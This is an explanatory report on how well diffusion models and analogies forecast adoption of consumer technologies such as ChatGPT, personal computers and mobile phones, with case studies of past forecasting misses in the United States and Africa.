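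The model assumes that people choose between ChatGPT and a search engine each time they want information online. At first, they don't know how useful ChatGPT will be to them. Each use gives them an impression that may be misleading, since the answer might be unusually good or wrong, and they average that impression with their previous opinion. People whose impressions are more reliable need fewer uses to form an accurate opinion. The model estimates this learning speed from how quickly people's choices change, and the value of ChatGPT from the choices they settle into.

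Younger people, men and people in jobs that language models can help with gained more from each use of ChatGPT and learned faster how useful it was to them. People with no college education, non-white people and people who made fewer of their searches in English also gained more from each use, but they learned more slowly. By the model's estimates, once users know how useful ChatGPT is to them, the odds of choosing it over a search engine are about 1.7 times as high for those with no college education as for otherwise similar users with some. But those without college need about 30 percent more uses to learn as much. The odds for non-white users are about 2.5 times those of comparable white users, and non-white users need about twice as many uses to learn as much.

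Ma and colleagues measured the value of ChatGPT against search engines. People without a college education may have gained more because someone who finds it hard to phrase a search or read through ten results benefits more from a plain answer, while people with a college education do well with either tool. The two groups are almost using ChatGPT for different purposes, since one wants a slightly faster search engine and the other wants something that does what search engines never did for them. A forecaster who hears mostly from college-educated users would underestimate both how many people will eventually adopt the product and how heavily they will use it.

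The estimates of value are more robust than the estimates of learning speed. When the researchers treated age as a continuous number instead of three age bands, the difference in learning speed by education almost disappeared and the difference by language reversed. The difference by race remained in every check, but it became much smaller when they left out the most active 1 percent of users. In every version of the analysis, all three groups still gained more from each use.

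Slow learners can give up on a product too early. Ma and colleagues simulated a woman aged 35 to 47 with the characteristics of a slow learner. After a few poor answers she went back to search engines, and because she no longer used ChatGPT, she never discovered she had been wrong about it. The researchers call this a "belief trap". In the simulations, 200 to 400 practice uses at the start cut a slow learner's risk of getting trapped to about that of a fast learner. Reading news about ChatGPT at the average rate would have taken two to four years to have the same effect.

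The model predicts the trap, but the researchers did not observe it happening to particular people. Their simulated woman is also an extreme case, because she made none of her searches in English, while the average person in the sample made 79 percent of theirs in English. Only 42 of the 1,386 people who tried ChatGPT stopped after one use, but this is weak evidence against the trap because opening the page counted as a use. The model also assumes that the product stays the same, so the researchers had to check separately that their results held before GPT-4's release in March 2023.

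If slow learners eventually discover how useful the product is to them, perhaps because an employer trains them or a relative shows them what to ask, a forecast based on their early use will be too low. If they never do, the forecast will be about right, even though the product could be more useful to them than their use suggests. Asking non-users whether they are interested does not distinguish these cases, because their answers reflect what they believe now. Mistaken beliefs can also make a forecast too high, because people who sign up expecting too much are counted as adopters and then leave.

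### Whom people learn from

Early adopters also affect what later adopters do, by showing them how a product works or by making it look worth having. This effect is hard to measure from ordinary sales data, which don't show how a product would have spread if different people had adopted it first. Catalini and Tucker (2016) had an unusual opportunity to study this in *Seeding the S-Curve*. In 2014, a student club at MIT raised enough money to offer all 4,494 undergraduates $100 each in bitcoin, which few of them had used.

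Students had five days to join a waiting list for bitcoin, and 3,108 did. Catalini and Tucker classed the first quarter to sign up, 777 students, as natural early adopters. These students were more likely than the rest to be strong programmers or to have released a phone app. The researchers then made a random half of all the students wait two weeks longer than the others, so some of the keenest students got bitcoin after less interested classmates.

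Waiting for their bitcoin made little difference to most students. Within two weeks of receiving it, 9.6 percent of those who had waited exchanged it for dollars, compared with 9.8 percent of those who had not. Among the natural early adopters, the figures were 18.3 percent and 10.8 percent. The effect was strongest in small dormitories, where everyone could tell who had been left out, but there was no clear effect among students living off campus. Catalini and Tucker concluded that some early adopters value being first and lose interest when they are not.

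The two-week delay for a few hundred early adopters seems to have affected many students who had not been delayed themselves. Dormitories where an above-median share of the early adopters had to wait lost bitcoin users faster than the others, and were 45 percent less active by the end of the study. MIT News' *Bitcoin study* quotes Catalini suggesting that other students may have relied on the early adopters to learn about the technology.

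The experiment is limited as evidence about adoption because everyone received the product free, so it measured who gave it up. Students who gave it up also received $100, an incentive most products don't offer. The students lived close together at a technical university, and Catalini and Tucker acknowledged that this may have amplified the effect. The 45 percent figure is less certain than the cash-out rates because it comes from comparing dormitories, and there were far fewer dormitories than students.

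Still, it suggests that q is not a fixed property of a product. A forecaster who estimates q from a launch led by enthusiasts measures how well those enthusiasts spread the product to their friends. If the company later pushes the product on everyone at once, for instance by installing it on every phone, the enthusiasts may lose interest and the estimate may be too high. New users who know no enthusiasts may also be slower to learn what the product is good for.

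In *Crossing the Chasm* (1991), the marketing consultant Geoffrey Moore argued that early buyers of high-technology products are visionaries who will put up with an unfinished product to get ahead of their competitors. The next group, the pragmatists, want a complete and reliable product, and they trust recommendations from other pragmatists. At first no pragmatists use the product, so none can recommend it and sales stall. Many products never cross this gap, or "chasm". When sales stall, a forecast that extends the early growth will be too high.

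Moore drew his argument mainly from his experience with technology companies selling to businesses. Rogers saw no pronounced breaks between his categories, and the early ChatGPT users whom Gerling and colleagues surveyed were not all visionaries, since more than half were lukewarm. But sales do sometimes fall in the middle of growth. In *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis (2011) examined the sales of ten household products in 19 countries and found that such dips were common and averaged nearly 30 percent. They judged that a gap between groups of adopters helped explain the dips for information and entertainment products, while recessions and changes of technology better explained those for kitchen and laundry appliances.

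In the two-segment example, a gap between the groups can produce a badly misleading dip in new adoption. If B's p is cut from 0.005 to 0.0005 and everything else stays the same, hardly anyone in B adopts until others in B have. New adoption peaks at about 4.7 million a year soon after year four, then falls below 3 million around year eight and a half. It later climbs to more than 6 million a year around year fourteen, when B reaches its own peak.

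A forecaster who assumed the first peak was the only one would double the roughly 14 million adopters at that point and predict a market of about 29 million, when the true ceiling is 80 million. The drop in sales over the next four years would seem to confirm the forecast, since the total would be about 30 million at the bottom of the dip. A forecaster who believed in the chasm would expect sales to recover once the first pragmatists were satisfied, and here that would be correct. But if B's p were zero, nobody in B would ever start. Sales would look almost the same until about year five, just after the peak, but by year eight and a half they would be only about half as high as if B had started, and still falling. To tell the two cases apart early, the forecaster has to find out whether anyone in B has started using the product and whether they have kept using it.

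## How well do analogies with earlier products work?

A company that has not yet launched its product has no sales history to fit a curve to. It can make an analogy forecast instead, using the adoption curve of one or more earlier products. Unlike a new product's early sales, an earlier product's full curve includes later adopters. Those people adopted a different product, often in a different decade, so the forecaster has to assume that the new product will reach its later adopters in much the same way.

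### Borrowing a curve

Cronrath and Zock, in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations by Analogies*, describe the method in six steps. The forecaster picks earlier products and fits the Bass model to each one's sales history, which gives a p and a q for each. Potential customers then rate how much each feature of the new product matters to them and how far each earlier product shares it. The forecaster uses these ratings to combine the earlier products' values into a single p and q for the new product, estimates its market potential, m, and draws the curve.

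The ceiling has to be estimated separately because two products can spread at the same speed and end up with very different numbers of users. As with a product already on sale, forecasters can use a survey of buying intentions. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) describes how researchers ask people how likely they are to buy, turn the answers into a probability, and multiply it by the size of the market. If the probability is 20 percent and there are 50 million households, the ceiling, m, is 10 million. Other forecasters use demographic data or ask managers.

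The ratings come from a procedure that the marketing researcher R. J. Thomas proposed in 1985. For each earlier product, the forecaster multiplies the importance of each feature by the degree to which the product has it, then adds up the results to get the product's weight. The new product's p and q are the weighted averages of the earlier products' values.

Cronrath and Zock illustrated this with a service that would let airline passengers use their own mobile phones in flight. Their analogies were mobile phones (p = 0.0065 and q = 0.456 in Europe) and pagers (p = 0.00013 and q = 0.144). They kept the real ratings confidential, but the forecast depends heavily on how the two analogies are weighted. Adoption would peak after about 9 years using only mobile phones and after about 49 using only pagers. It would peak after about 11 years if mobile phones got three-quarters of the weight, and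 after about 15 with equal weights.

The figure for pagers also depends on the assumed ceiling. European pagers never had more than about 3.5 million users before mobile phones replaced them, but Cronrath and Zock fitted pager sales to the 770 million ceiling they used for mobile phones. A fit to the smaller ceiling would have put the peak decades earlier. So even a forecaster who borrows only p and q is relying on a guess about the size of the old product's market.

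*The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) raises other objections to Thomas's procedure. The criteria for choosing analogies are vague, and the ratings require either an expensive survey or expert judgement, both of which can be biased. People asked to name an analogy may pick one that is recent or easy to recall, or one that resembles the new product only on the surface.

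In 2007 the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong proposed structured analogies, a more disciplined way of using expert judgement. Experts list as many similar past cases as they can, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present case. An administrator then derives the forecast, so the experts cannot adjust it to suit their first impression. Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight conflicts. Unaided experts predicted the decisions correctly 32 percent of the time, hardly better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were correct 46 percent of the time. The experts only had to choose among a few possible decisions, so the test does not show that the procedure would work for an adoption curve.

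### The DirecTV forecast

The method's best-known success is the 1992 forecast for DirecTV, an American satellite television service that was two years from launch. Bass, Gordon and colleagues (2001), in *DIRECTV*, took the model's values partly from a survey of what potential customers said they would do and partly from "guessing by analogy". They asked managers, who chose cable, whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable television subscriptions in the 1980s. The researchers later compared the forecast with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 and called it "quite good".

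DirecTV had an unusually close predecessor, since cable companies were already selling households extra channels for a monthly fee. Most new products have nothing so similar. The evidence is also limited to five yearly figures for one product, reported by the people who made the forecast, and companies have less reason to publish forecasts that failed. Accuracy over those five years is weak evidence about later adopters, because early sales are a poor guide to how many people will eventually adopt a product.

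Other early tests were no stronger. Goodwin and colleagues found that Thomas had checked his forecasts against two data points. They also found that a 1993 forecast for high-definition television had no sales to check against, so its author compared it with other people's forecasts.

### Twenty-one products

Goodwin and colleagues ran a much larger test with American sales records for consumer electronics. They used 23 products launched before 1995, such as black-and-white televisions, fax machines and camcorders, to forecast 21 launched later, such as digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. To imitate a forecaster working at the time, they fitted the Bass model to the older products using only sales up to 1995. They then compared the forecasts with 210 yearly sales figures.

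Error here is the average miss in a year, as a percentage of the product's average yearly sales. For a product that sells two million units in an average year, a 50 percent error means the forecast is off by a million units a year on average. The results are also reported without one product, the personal video recorder, because its errors were so large.

| Where p and q came from | Average error | Without personal video recorders |
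| --- | --- | --- |
| Published values, average of 13 products | 103.1% | 89.7% |
| Published values, average of 9 products | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| One earlier product chosen at random | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| The most similar earlier product | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| The three most similar | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| The five most similar | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| All 23 earlier products | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| Regression on product features | 53.8% | 51.0% |
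| The best single analogy, known only in hindsight | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| The new product's own sales | 13.7% | 14.0% |

Goodwin and colleagues found that choosing the most similar earlier product as an analogy did not significantly improve forecasts over choosing one at random. They scored similarity on 13 features, including whether the product was portable, whether people used it mainly for entertainment, and how many days someone on an average income would have to work to buy it. Averaging several analogies did help, even when they were chosen at random, but using more than five or six added little.

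The last two rows help explain the sources of error. Even a Bass curve fitted to the product's own sales was off by about 14 percent, because real sales do not follow the curve exactly. The best single analogy was off by about 30 percent, because no earlier product spread in quite the same way. The rest of the error comes from not knowing beforehand which earlier product will be the best match. A forecaster also could not know how well the method would work for a given product. The error from averaging all 23 analogies ranged from 12 percent for cable receivers to 116 percent for personal video recorders.

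The errors were large partly because the later products spread faster. Their q was higher, even after Goodwin and colleagues allowed for the tendency of short sales histories to inflate it. They suggested that the internet had strengthened word of mouth, and they cited other researchers who thought that prices now fall faster. The regression, which predicted q from a product's features, gave values that were 0.26 too low on average. If a product has a p of 0.02 and a true q of 0.66, a forecaster who uses a q of 0.40 will put the peak in year seven instead of year five, and the actual peak will be almost 60 percent higher than forecast.

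Choosing analogies from the same product category would probably not help much. Goodwin and colleagues analysed published data on 54 products, including farm machinery, medical equipment and household appliances, and found no significant difference in p or q between categories after allowing for launch date, market size and the length of the sales history.

A real forecaster should expect larger errors than these. Goodwin and colleagues took each new product's ceiling, m, from its own later sales, which a forecaster would not have. If a company's estimate of m is 30 percent too low, its forecast for every year will be 30 percent lower as a result. They also left out earlier products with fewer than five years of sales figures, so the analogies are mostly products that lasted, and a company that uses them is assuming that its own product will last too. But the records include repeat purchases,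 which the Bass model was not built to predict, so forecasts of first purchases alone might do somewhat better.

Companies' own forecasts do not seem to be more accurate than forecasts by analogy. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1967 study of 16 firms whose forecasts for new consumer products had an average error of 49 percent. An analogy may therefore be as good as a company's own forecast, but it is not accurate enough to determine how large a factory to build.

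### Comparing AI with the PC, the internet and the smartphone

Forecasters have compared AI mostly with the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. The most careful comparison is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). In August and November 2024, the researchers surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request. They copied the wording of government surveys that had asked about computers since 1984, and counted years from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022.

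After two years, 39.6 percent of respondents used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20 percent after two years and the PC about 20 percent after three. Adoption at work was similar for the PC and AI, with the PC at 25 percent after three years and AI at 26.5 percent after two.

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) updated these figures when they published the paper in a journal. They put overall use in late 2024 at 45 percent, a revision of about five percentage points. That was enough to change their description of adoption at work from "as fast as" the PC to "faster than" the PC.

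Later survey data allow a rough test of the internet and PC analogies. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), an earlier summary of the same research, the internet took about five years to reach 40 percent adoption and the PC about twelve. After that, the internet gained roughly ten percentage points a year for two years, while the PC gained about three a year. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which continues the surveys, put AI use at 60.8 percent in August 2026. A forecast starting from 45 percent in late 2024 would have been about right if it had followed the internet's growth, and about ten points too low if it had followed the PC's.

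In 2024 nobody could have known which of the two to follow, and the internet may not remain the better guide. Internet adoption slowed sharply after about 60 percent and took about another 13 years to reach 75 percent. If AI did the same, it would reach 75 percent around 2039. But some late internet adopters probably could not afford or get a connection, and both obstacles would slow AI adoption less.

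*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, by Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, combined several analogies, an approach the electronics results support. Arnon averaged the workplace adoption curves of the PC, the internet, the smartphone and cloud computing, each of which reached between 40 and 50 percent of workers in its first decade. Arnon then used their common pattern to extend AI's curve to 35 years after ChatGPT's launch, with adoption nearly complete within about 15 years. However, 45.2 percent of workers already used AI for their jobs by the spring of 2026, less than four years after the launch, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming.

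The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, because Arnon's four curves use different measures of adoption. For the PC and the internet, workers reported whether they used them. For cloud computing, Arnon counted everyone employed at a firm that used it, whether or not they used it themselves. The smartphone figure is the share of industries, weighted by job advertisements, in which at least 2 percent of advertisements mentioned smartphones. Averaging several analogies reduces the error from choosing a bad one, but it doesn't correct for differences in what the curves measure.

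### Choosing a starting date

All these comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues acknowledged that three popular computers, including the Apple II, came out in 1977, and that PC adoption would look slower if they counted from then. They said they chose their dates partly based on ChatGPT's answers about the first mass-market product for each technology.

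By the tracker's dates, AI reached about 44 percent of workers in roughly 3.5 years, a third of the 10.5 years the PC took. If PC adoption is counted from 1977, it took about 14.5 years, and AI was about four times as fast. If AI adoption is instead counted from 2020, when OpenAI released its earlier language model GPT-3, it took about 5.5 years and was only about twice as fast as the PC. AI is faster in each case, but a forecaster who projects its lead forward would get quite different results depending on the start dates.

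The smartphone's starting date is just as uncertain. Arnon counted from the iPhone's release in 2007, but the sales records that Goodwin and colleagues used begin in 2003. The choice of date can make a large difference, as it does for electricity. CCIA (2025), an American technology industry group, counted from 1882, when Edison's first power station began supplying part of Manhattan. On that basis, electricity took about three decades to reach a tenth of American homes. ChatGPT was available across the country from its first day, so much of the difference between the two curves comes from comparing a local power station with a nationwide product.

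Epoch AI fitted a trend to how long many household technologies took to spread, rather than relying on one product, and allowed for later technologies spreading faster. The trend implied that AI would take about 8 years to reach 10 percent of Americans and about 12 to reach 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates that 10 percent of Americans were using ChatGPT alone every week in just under 2 years. The trend covers households and the ChatGPT estimate covers individuals, but this probably makes the gap look smaller, because one computer in a home counts everyone there as a user.

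### Choosing what counts as use

*The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026*, by the market research company Forrester, described AI's growth as similar to the smartphone's. Eight years after the first iPhone, 68 percent of American consumers said that a smartphone was their main phone. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, 38 percent of American adults online said they had used generative AI. But the second figure would include anyone who had tried a chatbot once, whereas people normally use their main phone every day. Forrester also found that 24 percent of generative AI users worldwide used it daily. If the American share is similar, only about 9 percent of online adults were daily users, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 68 percent.

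The government did not ask people how often they used computers, so the PC comparison has the same problem. In late 2024, 26.5 percent of workers used AI for their jobs, but only 9 percent used it every workday. If most of the workers who used a computer in 1984 did so every day, as a secretary with a word processor would have, the PC was well ahead of AI in daily use at the same stage.

By 2026 the gap between definitions of adoption had become very wide. Wham (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, reported that 75 percent of American adults had used generative AI and 30 percent used it every day. The PC reached 30 percent about seven or eight years after 1981 and 70 percent after 22 years. So four years after ChatGPT, AI was a few years ahead of the PC if adoption means daily use, or about two decades ahead if it means having ever used it.

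Surveys of firms show lower AI adoption than surveys of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) put adoption at the end of 2025 at about 18 percent of firms and about 41 percent of workers. In November 2025, the Census Bureau also changed its business survey from asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" to asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A forecaster who fitted a curve across the change could mistake the effect of the new wording for faster adoption.

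Old surveys can also make a technology's growth look smoother than it was. The government asked about computer use only six times between 1984 and 2003, and the PC's curve rises steadily between those points. The AI surveys are quarterly, and the share of workers using AI for their jobs fell from 45.2 percent in the spring of 2026 to 40.5 percent in August. That may be noise or a real decline. The PC data can't show whether such dips are normal, because a dip between two surveys would not have been recorded.

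### A product that needs no new device

People had to buy equipment to start using the PC, the internet or the smartphone, and the internet also required a subscription. ChatGPT ran in a web browser and had a free version. Bick and colleagues note that 96.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so almost all of them could have tried it at once. Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, also attributed AI's rapid adoption partly to its running on existing digital infrastructure.

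The difference between home and work supports this explanation. Outside work, 34 percent of people used AI after two years, while 5 percent used a PC after three. At work, where the employer paid for the computer, adoption rates were nearly equal in the original figures. The later revision put AI use at work in 2024 at 31 to 33 percent, which widens the gap, but it is still much smaller than the gap outside work. Bick and colleagues add that similar adoption at work does not mean the two technologies were equally useful, because AI cost so much less to adopt.

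The PC spread slowly partly because people waited until prices fell enough for them to afford one. AI users do not face that delay, so a forecast based on the PC's adoption curve would put first use of AI far too low in the early years.

A forecast based on PC adoption could be too low for the number of people who try AI but too high for the number who keep using it. Even the PC's later adopters had decided it was worth the money, and having paid for it gave them a good reason to keep using it. Many of AI's later adopters will not have made such a decision, since someone who types one question into a free chatbot loses nothing by never going back.

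Free apps are a closer analogy for the number of people who try a chatbot. Epoch AI compared how long various services took to reach 100 million users. ChatGPT took about two months, and Epoch AI found only two services that were likely faster, the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads, which both ran on phones that people already owned. But forecasting subscriptions would need a different analogy, because people who can sign up for free on the first day may take years to decide that the paid version is worth the price.

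## Which consumer technology forecasts missed, and did they miss because of unexpected users?

Past forecasts can show how large the errors were and whether later adopters caused them. Answering both questions requires a dated expectation, a measured outcome, and evidence of who made the difference. Many well-known stories of bad predictions don't help because nobody gave a number or a date. The evidence about users is usually the weakest of the three. A forecast can also miss because the price fell, the product improved, or the first users wanted more of it than anyone expected.

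### The telephone

In a history of American telephone advertising, Fischer (1990) found that the industry saw the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed people would use it the same way. Companies sold it mainly for business and secondarily for running a household. Women used it to talk to friends and relatives, which the companies at first discouraged.

Smithsonian Magazine describes a 1909 survey in which a telephone company manager classed 30 percent of calls as "idle gossip", averaging 7.5 minutes each. If the other calls averaged three minutes, gossip took up about half of the time on the lines. Where companies charged a flat rate for local calls, these conversations used capacity but brought in little money, which helps explain the industry's hostility to them. The companies later realised they could sell more lines by advertising the telephone as a way to keep in touch.

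Fischer credited consumers entirely with making the telephone sociable. The evidence about users is therefore fairly good, although the 1909 figure comes from one manager who disliked chitchat and decided for himself what counted as gossip. But the industry's expectation was about how people would use the telephone, and it included no number. This shows that a company can misunderstand its product's main use for years, but we can't say how large an error this would have caused in a forecast of subscribers.

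Telephone ownership later fell, which a forecaster in 1920 would have had little reason to expect. Fischer's *Technology's Retreat* (1987) reports that one million fewer American farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920, and that at least a third of the farm homes that once had a telephone lost it. The University of Michigan's Ford School gives the share of farms with a telephone as 39 percent in 1920 and 25 percent in 1940. This matches Fischer's figure, since the country had a little over six million farms in both years, so the number with telephones fell from about 2.5 million to about 1.5 million. Among all households, the share with a telephone fell from about 42 percent in 1929 to roughly a third during the Depression.

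Neither the Bass model nor the version that Libai and colleagues built for services can produce a fall like this. A 40 percent drop in users requires a change in something these models leave out, such as incomes, prices or service quality. The Ford School notes that rural telephone lines were deteriorating in the 1930s. A 1920 forecast of farm telephone use would have been far too high even if it had correctly identified who the users were and what they wanted.

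### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

A famous forecasting error in consumer technology concerns the mobile phone. As the story is usually told, AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones there would be by 2000, McKinsey answered 900,000, and AT&T left the business. The Federal Communications Commission counted 109.5 million mobile subscribers in the United States in December 2000, which was about 39 percent of the population and about 120 times the forecast.

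The 900,000 figure is better established than who made the forecast or which market it covered. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, from the newsletter So What?, credits McKinsey and treats the figure as worldwide. The Los Angeles Times' 1993 article *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* mentions only "a consultant's study" of the American market and hedges with the word "apparently". The marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia, writing around 1994, credited the forecast to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. According to Covell's company history, *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, the entrepreneur Craig McCaw found the figure in 1981 in a document AT&T had filed with the FCC.

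These accounts could all be partly true, since AT&T might have filed a figure that came from a consultant or from Bell Labs. But they are second-hand, and none reproduces the original document. Somebody probably forecast 900,000 American subscribers, and AT&T probably knew of the forecast, but the evidence that McKinsey wrote it is weak.

The date is also open to doubt. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999), a trade press article, reports that many early estimates put the number of subscribers below one million by 1990. That is close to the famous figure but ten years earlier, so the date may have changed in retelling. Even for 1990, the forecast would have been too low, because the number of subscribers passed one million in 1987.

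*Overestimating Wireless Demand* (Mehta and Musey, 2015) describes how uncertain figures come to look like facts. American officials claimed that intellectual property theft had cost the country 750,000 jobs. The number began as the top of a broad range, but as people repeated it they dropped the range and then the words "up to". Government agencies quoted it, which made it look official, and it stayed in use for almost 25 years. People may have simplified the story of the 900,000 phones in a similar way.

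It's also doubtful that the forecast drove AT&T out of the business. Davis recounts in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* that AT&T offered in 1979 to build systems covering 70 cities within five years, and that one of its subsidiaries received the first licences. AT&T lost the business when the government broke the company up in 1984, because the settlement classed mobile service as local and gave it to the new regional telephone companies. AT&T may have fought less hard to keep it because of the low forecast, as the Los Angeles Times suggested. McCaw drew the opposite conclusion from the same forecast and used AT&T's data to persuade banks to lend him money for licences. AT&T agreed to buy his company for $12.6 billion in 1993.

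### Did new users cause the American miss?

Davis gives a better-documented forecast from the same period. In 1979 AT&T began a trial in Chicago, which later offered the service to 2,000 customers. One purpose was to estimate how many people in different types of business would subscribe and how demand would respond to price. The conventional estimate from the trial was that 2 percent of the population would eventually subscribe, or about 4.6 million people at the time. That was five times the famous figure, but by 2000 it was too low by a factor of about twenty.

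The trial was a good guide to the early years of the commercial service. A survey of 27 early systems found that they had 14 percent more subscribers after six months than their operators had originally forecast. No one would have known from an error that small that the long-range forecast was badly wrong.

Some of the later growth did come from a new group, personal users. Sheth and Sisodia report that business users bought 71 percent of the mobile phones sold in 1988, and personal users 25 percent. By 1994, 46.7 percent of customers were personal users and 45.6 percent were business users. The 1988 figures cover sales and the 1994 figures cover customers, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the direction of the change is clear.

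But business demand alone had already passed the forecasts. Sheth and Sisodia put the total at 20 million subscribers, of whom about 9 million would have been business users. Six years before 2000, that was already ten times the 900,000 subscribers predicted for that year, and about twice the number implied by the 2 percent estimate. The Chicago trial had studied business customers, so the forecasters underestimated demand from users they knew about as well as from unexpected ones.

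The product had changed in the meantime. The Chicago customers had phones installed in their vehicles. A hand-held phone cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s and less than $100 ten years later, and many companies gave phones away to customers who signed a contract. The lower price brought in personal users, but it also let employers give phones to many more employees. To predict the growth in either group, a forecaster would have needed to foresee the fall in price.

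Personal users spent less, so the error in revenue was smaller than the error in subscribers. The average American subscriber paid $197 a month in 1985. The FCC's figures for 2000 imply about $45 a month, with total revenue of $52.5 billion. A forecaster in 1985 who expected 900,000 subscribers in 2000, each paying $197 a month, would have predicted revenue of $2.1 billion a year. That is too low by a factor of about 25, compared with about 120 for subscribers. A forecaster who correctly predicted 109.5 million subscribers but kept the 1985 spending per person would have predicted revenue almost five times too high.

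Forecasters still underestimated cellular adoption after ten years of sales data. RCR Wireless reports that analysts in 1993 expected 25 million subscribers by 1997 and penetration of 13 to 19 percent in the largest cities by 2004. The United States had more than 60 million subscribers by early 1999, and by 2000 nationwide penetration was already twice the 19 percent forecast for the largest cities. In 1995 the FCC wrote that when cellular service began, nobody had predicted how popular it would become.

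Other countries had similar surprises. In *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, written for the International Telecommunication Union around 1996, Kelly said that forecasts from equipment makers, network operators and consultancies had consistently been too low for a decade. Growth had slowed and then surged again from early 1993 in virtually every country, which made many forecasts from only two years earlier useless. Kelly attributed the surge in Sweden to residential customers and to shops selling phones as everyday goods, in Germany to the switch to digital networks, in Hong Kong to the end of a capacity shortage, and in the Philippines to new competitors that cut prices. Residential users are the main explanation only in Sweden, although lower prices and extra capacity probably brought in new kinds of users elsewhere too.

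### Prepaid phones in Africa

Kenya offers a clearer case for the role of later users. Michael Joseph, who had run the mobile operator Safaricom since 2000, said in an interview that the original business plan predicted 400,000 customers in five years, "maybe" (Gabel, *Kenya*, 2008). *Safaricom Subscribers Hit 3 Million* (NextBillion, 2005) reports that the company announced its three millionth active subscriber in September 2005, just before the five years were up. That was 7.5 times the forecast.

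Sources disagree about what the 400,000 meant. The Economist's *Michael Joseph of Safaricom highlights the promise—and peril—of doing business* (2008) describes it as the level at which executives at Vodafone, the British company that controlled Safaricom, thought the whole Kenyan market would stop growing. But according to the 2005 announcement, Safaricom had hoped in 2000 to reach three million subscribers in 2020. A company could consistently expect 400,000 customers in 2005 and three million in 2020, which implies growth of about 14 percent a year, but it could not also have believed that the market would stop at 400,000. Joseph's version therefore seems more likely, although he and the company both gave their accounts after Safaricom had succeeded.

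Joseph decided early on to sell to "the man on the street" rather than to business people with chauffeurs. Safaricom launched a prepaid service in October 2000, so customers needed no contract or credit check. The company's timeline lists 26,000 subscribers in 2001 and a scratch card worth 100 shillings, a little over a dollar, in 2002 (Safaricom, 2022). In 2003, it adds, Safaricom began billing by the second and introduced a communal phone that let people make cheap calls without owning a phone. Growth came after these changes, and in 2005 Joseph credited that year's growth largely to expansion in rural areas.

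The comparison with Safaricom's rival is the best evidence that the way Safaricom sold its service mattered. Joseph said that the rival began with contracts and billed by the minute. Both companies operated in Kenya at the same time, and by 2008 he put Safaricom's market share at 85 percent. But he was describing a competitor he had beaten, and Safaricom also offered free customer service and low-cost phones, so prepaid credit can't fully explain its success. None of these accounts breaks down customers by income, so the claim that poorer Kenyans caused the miss rests on whom Safaricom targeted and where it expanded.

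When Gabel asked whether Kenyans wanted different products from Europeans or Americans, Joseph said not really, because the products were the same as in Europe "except cheaper". The unexpected customers mostly wanted what the first ones wanted, at a price and in amounts they could afford. Each spent less than a contract customer, but there were so many that Safaricom became the most profitable business in eastern and central Africa. Later they also took up a new use, and by 2008 they were sending each other $1.5 million a day through M-PESA, a service for transferring money by text message.

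Uganda shows how an operator's choice of customers can hide demand. Celtel launched there in 1995 for business people, expatriates and diplomats, with handsets at close to $1,000 and monthly bills in US dollars. It had 3,500 subscribers at the end of 1996, according to Financial Nigeria's *What phones in Africa taught the world about poverty*. MTN, a South African company, won a licence in 1998 and sold handsets for about $10 and airtime on prepaid scratch cards. MTN had 36,500 subscribers within a year. A forecaster who fitted a curve to Celtel's records would have predicted a tiny market, even from accurate records. The comparison isn't controlled, because two years had passed and handsets were getting cheaper everywhere.

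Prepaid credit appears to have played a smaller part in South Africa. When mobile service began there, forecasters expected 500,000 subscribers within five years, but there were more than two million after four, according to ITWeb, which mentions prepaid service only as adding to growth in 1998. In Nigeria, MTN planned for about 174,000 subscribers by the end of March 2002, about seven months after launch, but had 327,000, RCR Wireless reported that year.

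| Forecast | Time ahead | Predicted subscribers | Actual subscribers | Actual ÷ predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three largest American markets (average per market) | 6 months after launch | 9,191 | 11,029 | 1.2 |
| MTN Nigeria | About 7 months after launch | 174,000 | 327,000 | 1.9 |
| South Africa | 5 years | 500,000 | More than 2 million after 4 years | More than 4 |
| Safaricom, Kenya | 5 years | 400,000 | 3 million | 7.5 |
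| United States | About 19 years | 900,000 | 109.5 million | 122 |

The forecasts that looked further ahead missed by more. If the error grew at a steady rate, the gap between forecast and outcome widened by about 29 percent a year for the American forecast and about 50 percent a year for the Kenyan one. The American forecast is more famous, but much of its error comes from looking about 19 years ahead.

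Later adopters can't explain the errors in the first two rows, because there were no later adopters yet. MTN had more first customers in Nigeria than it had planned for. Later adopters are a more plausible explanation for the larger errors, and the best evidence for this comes from Kenya.

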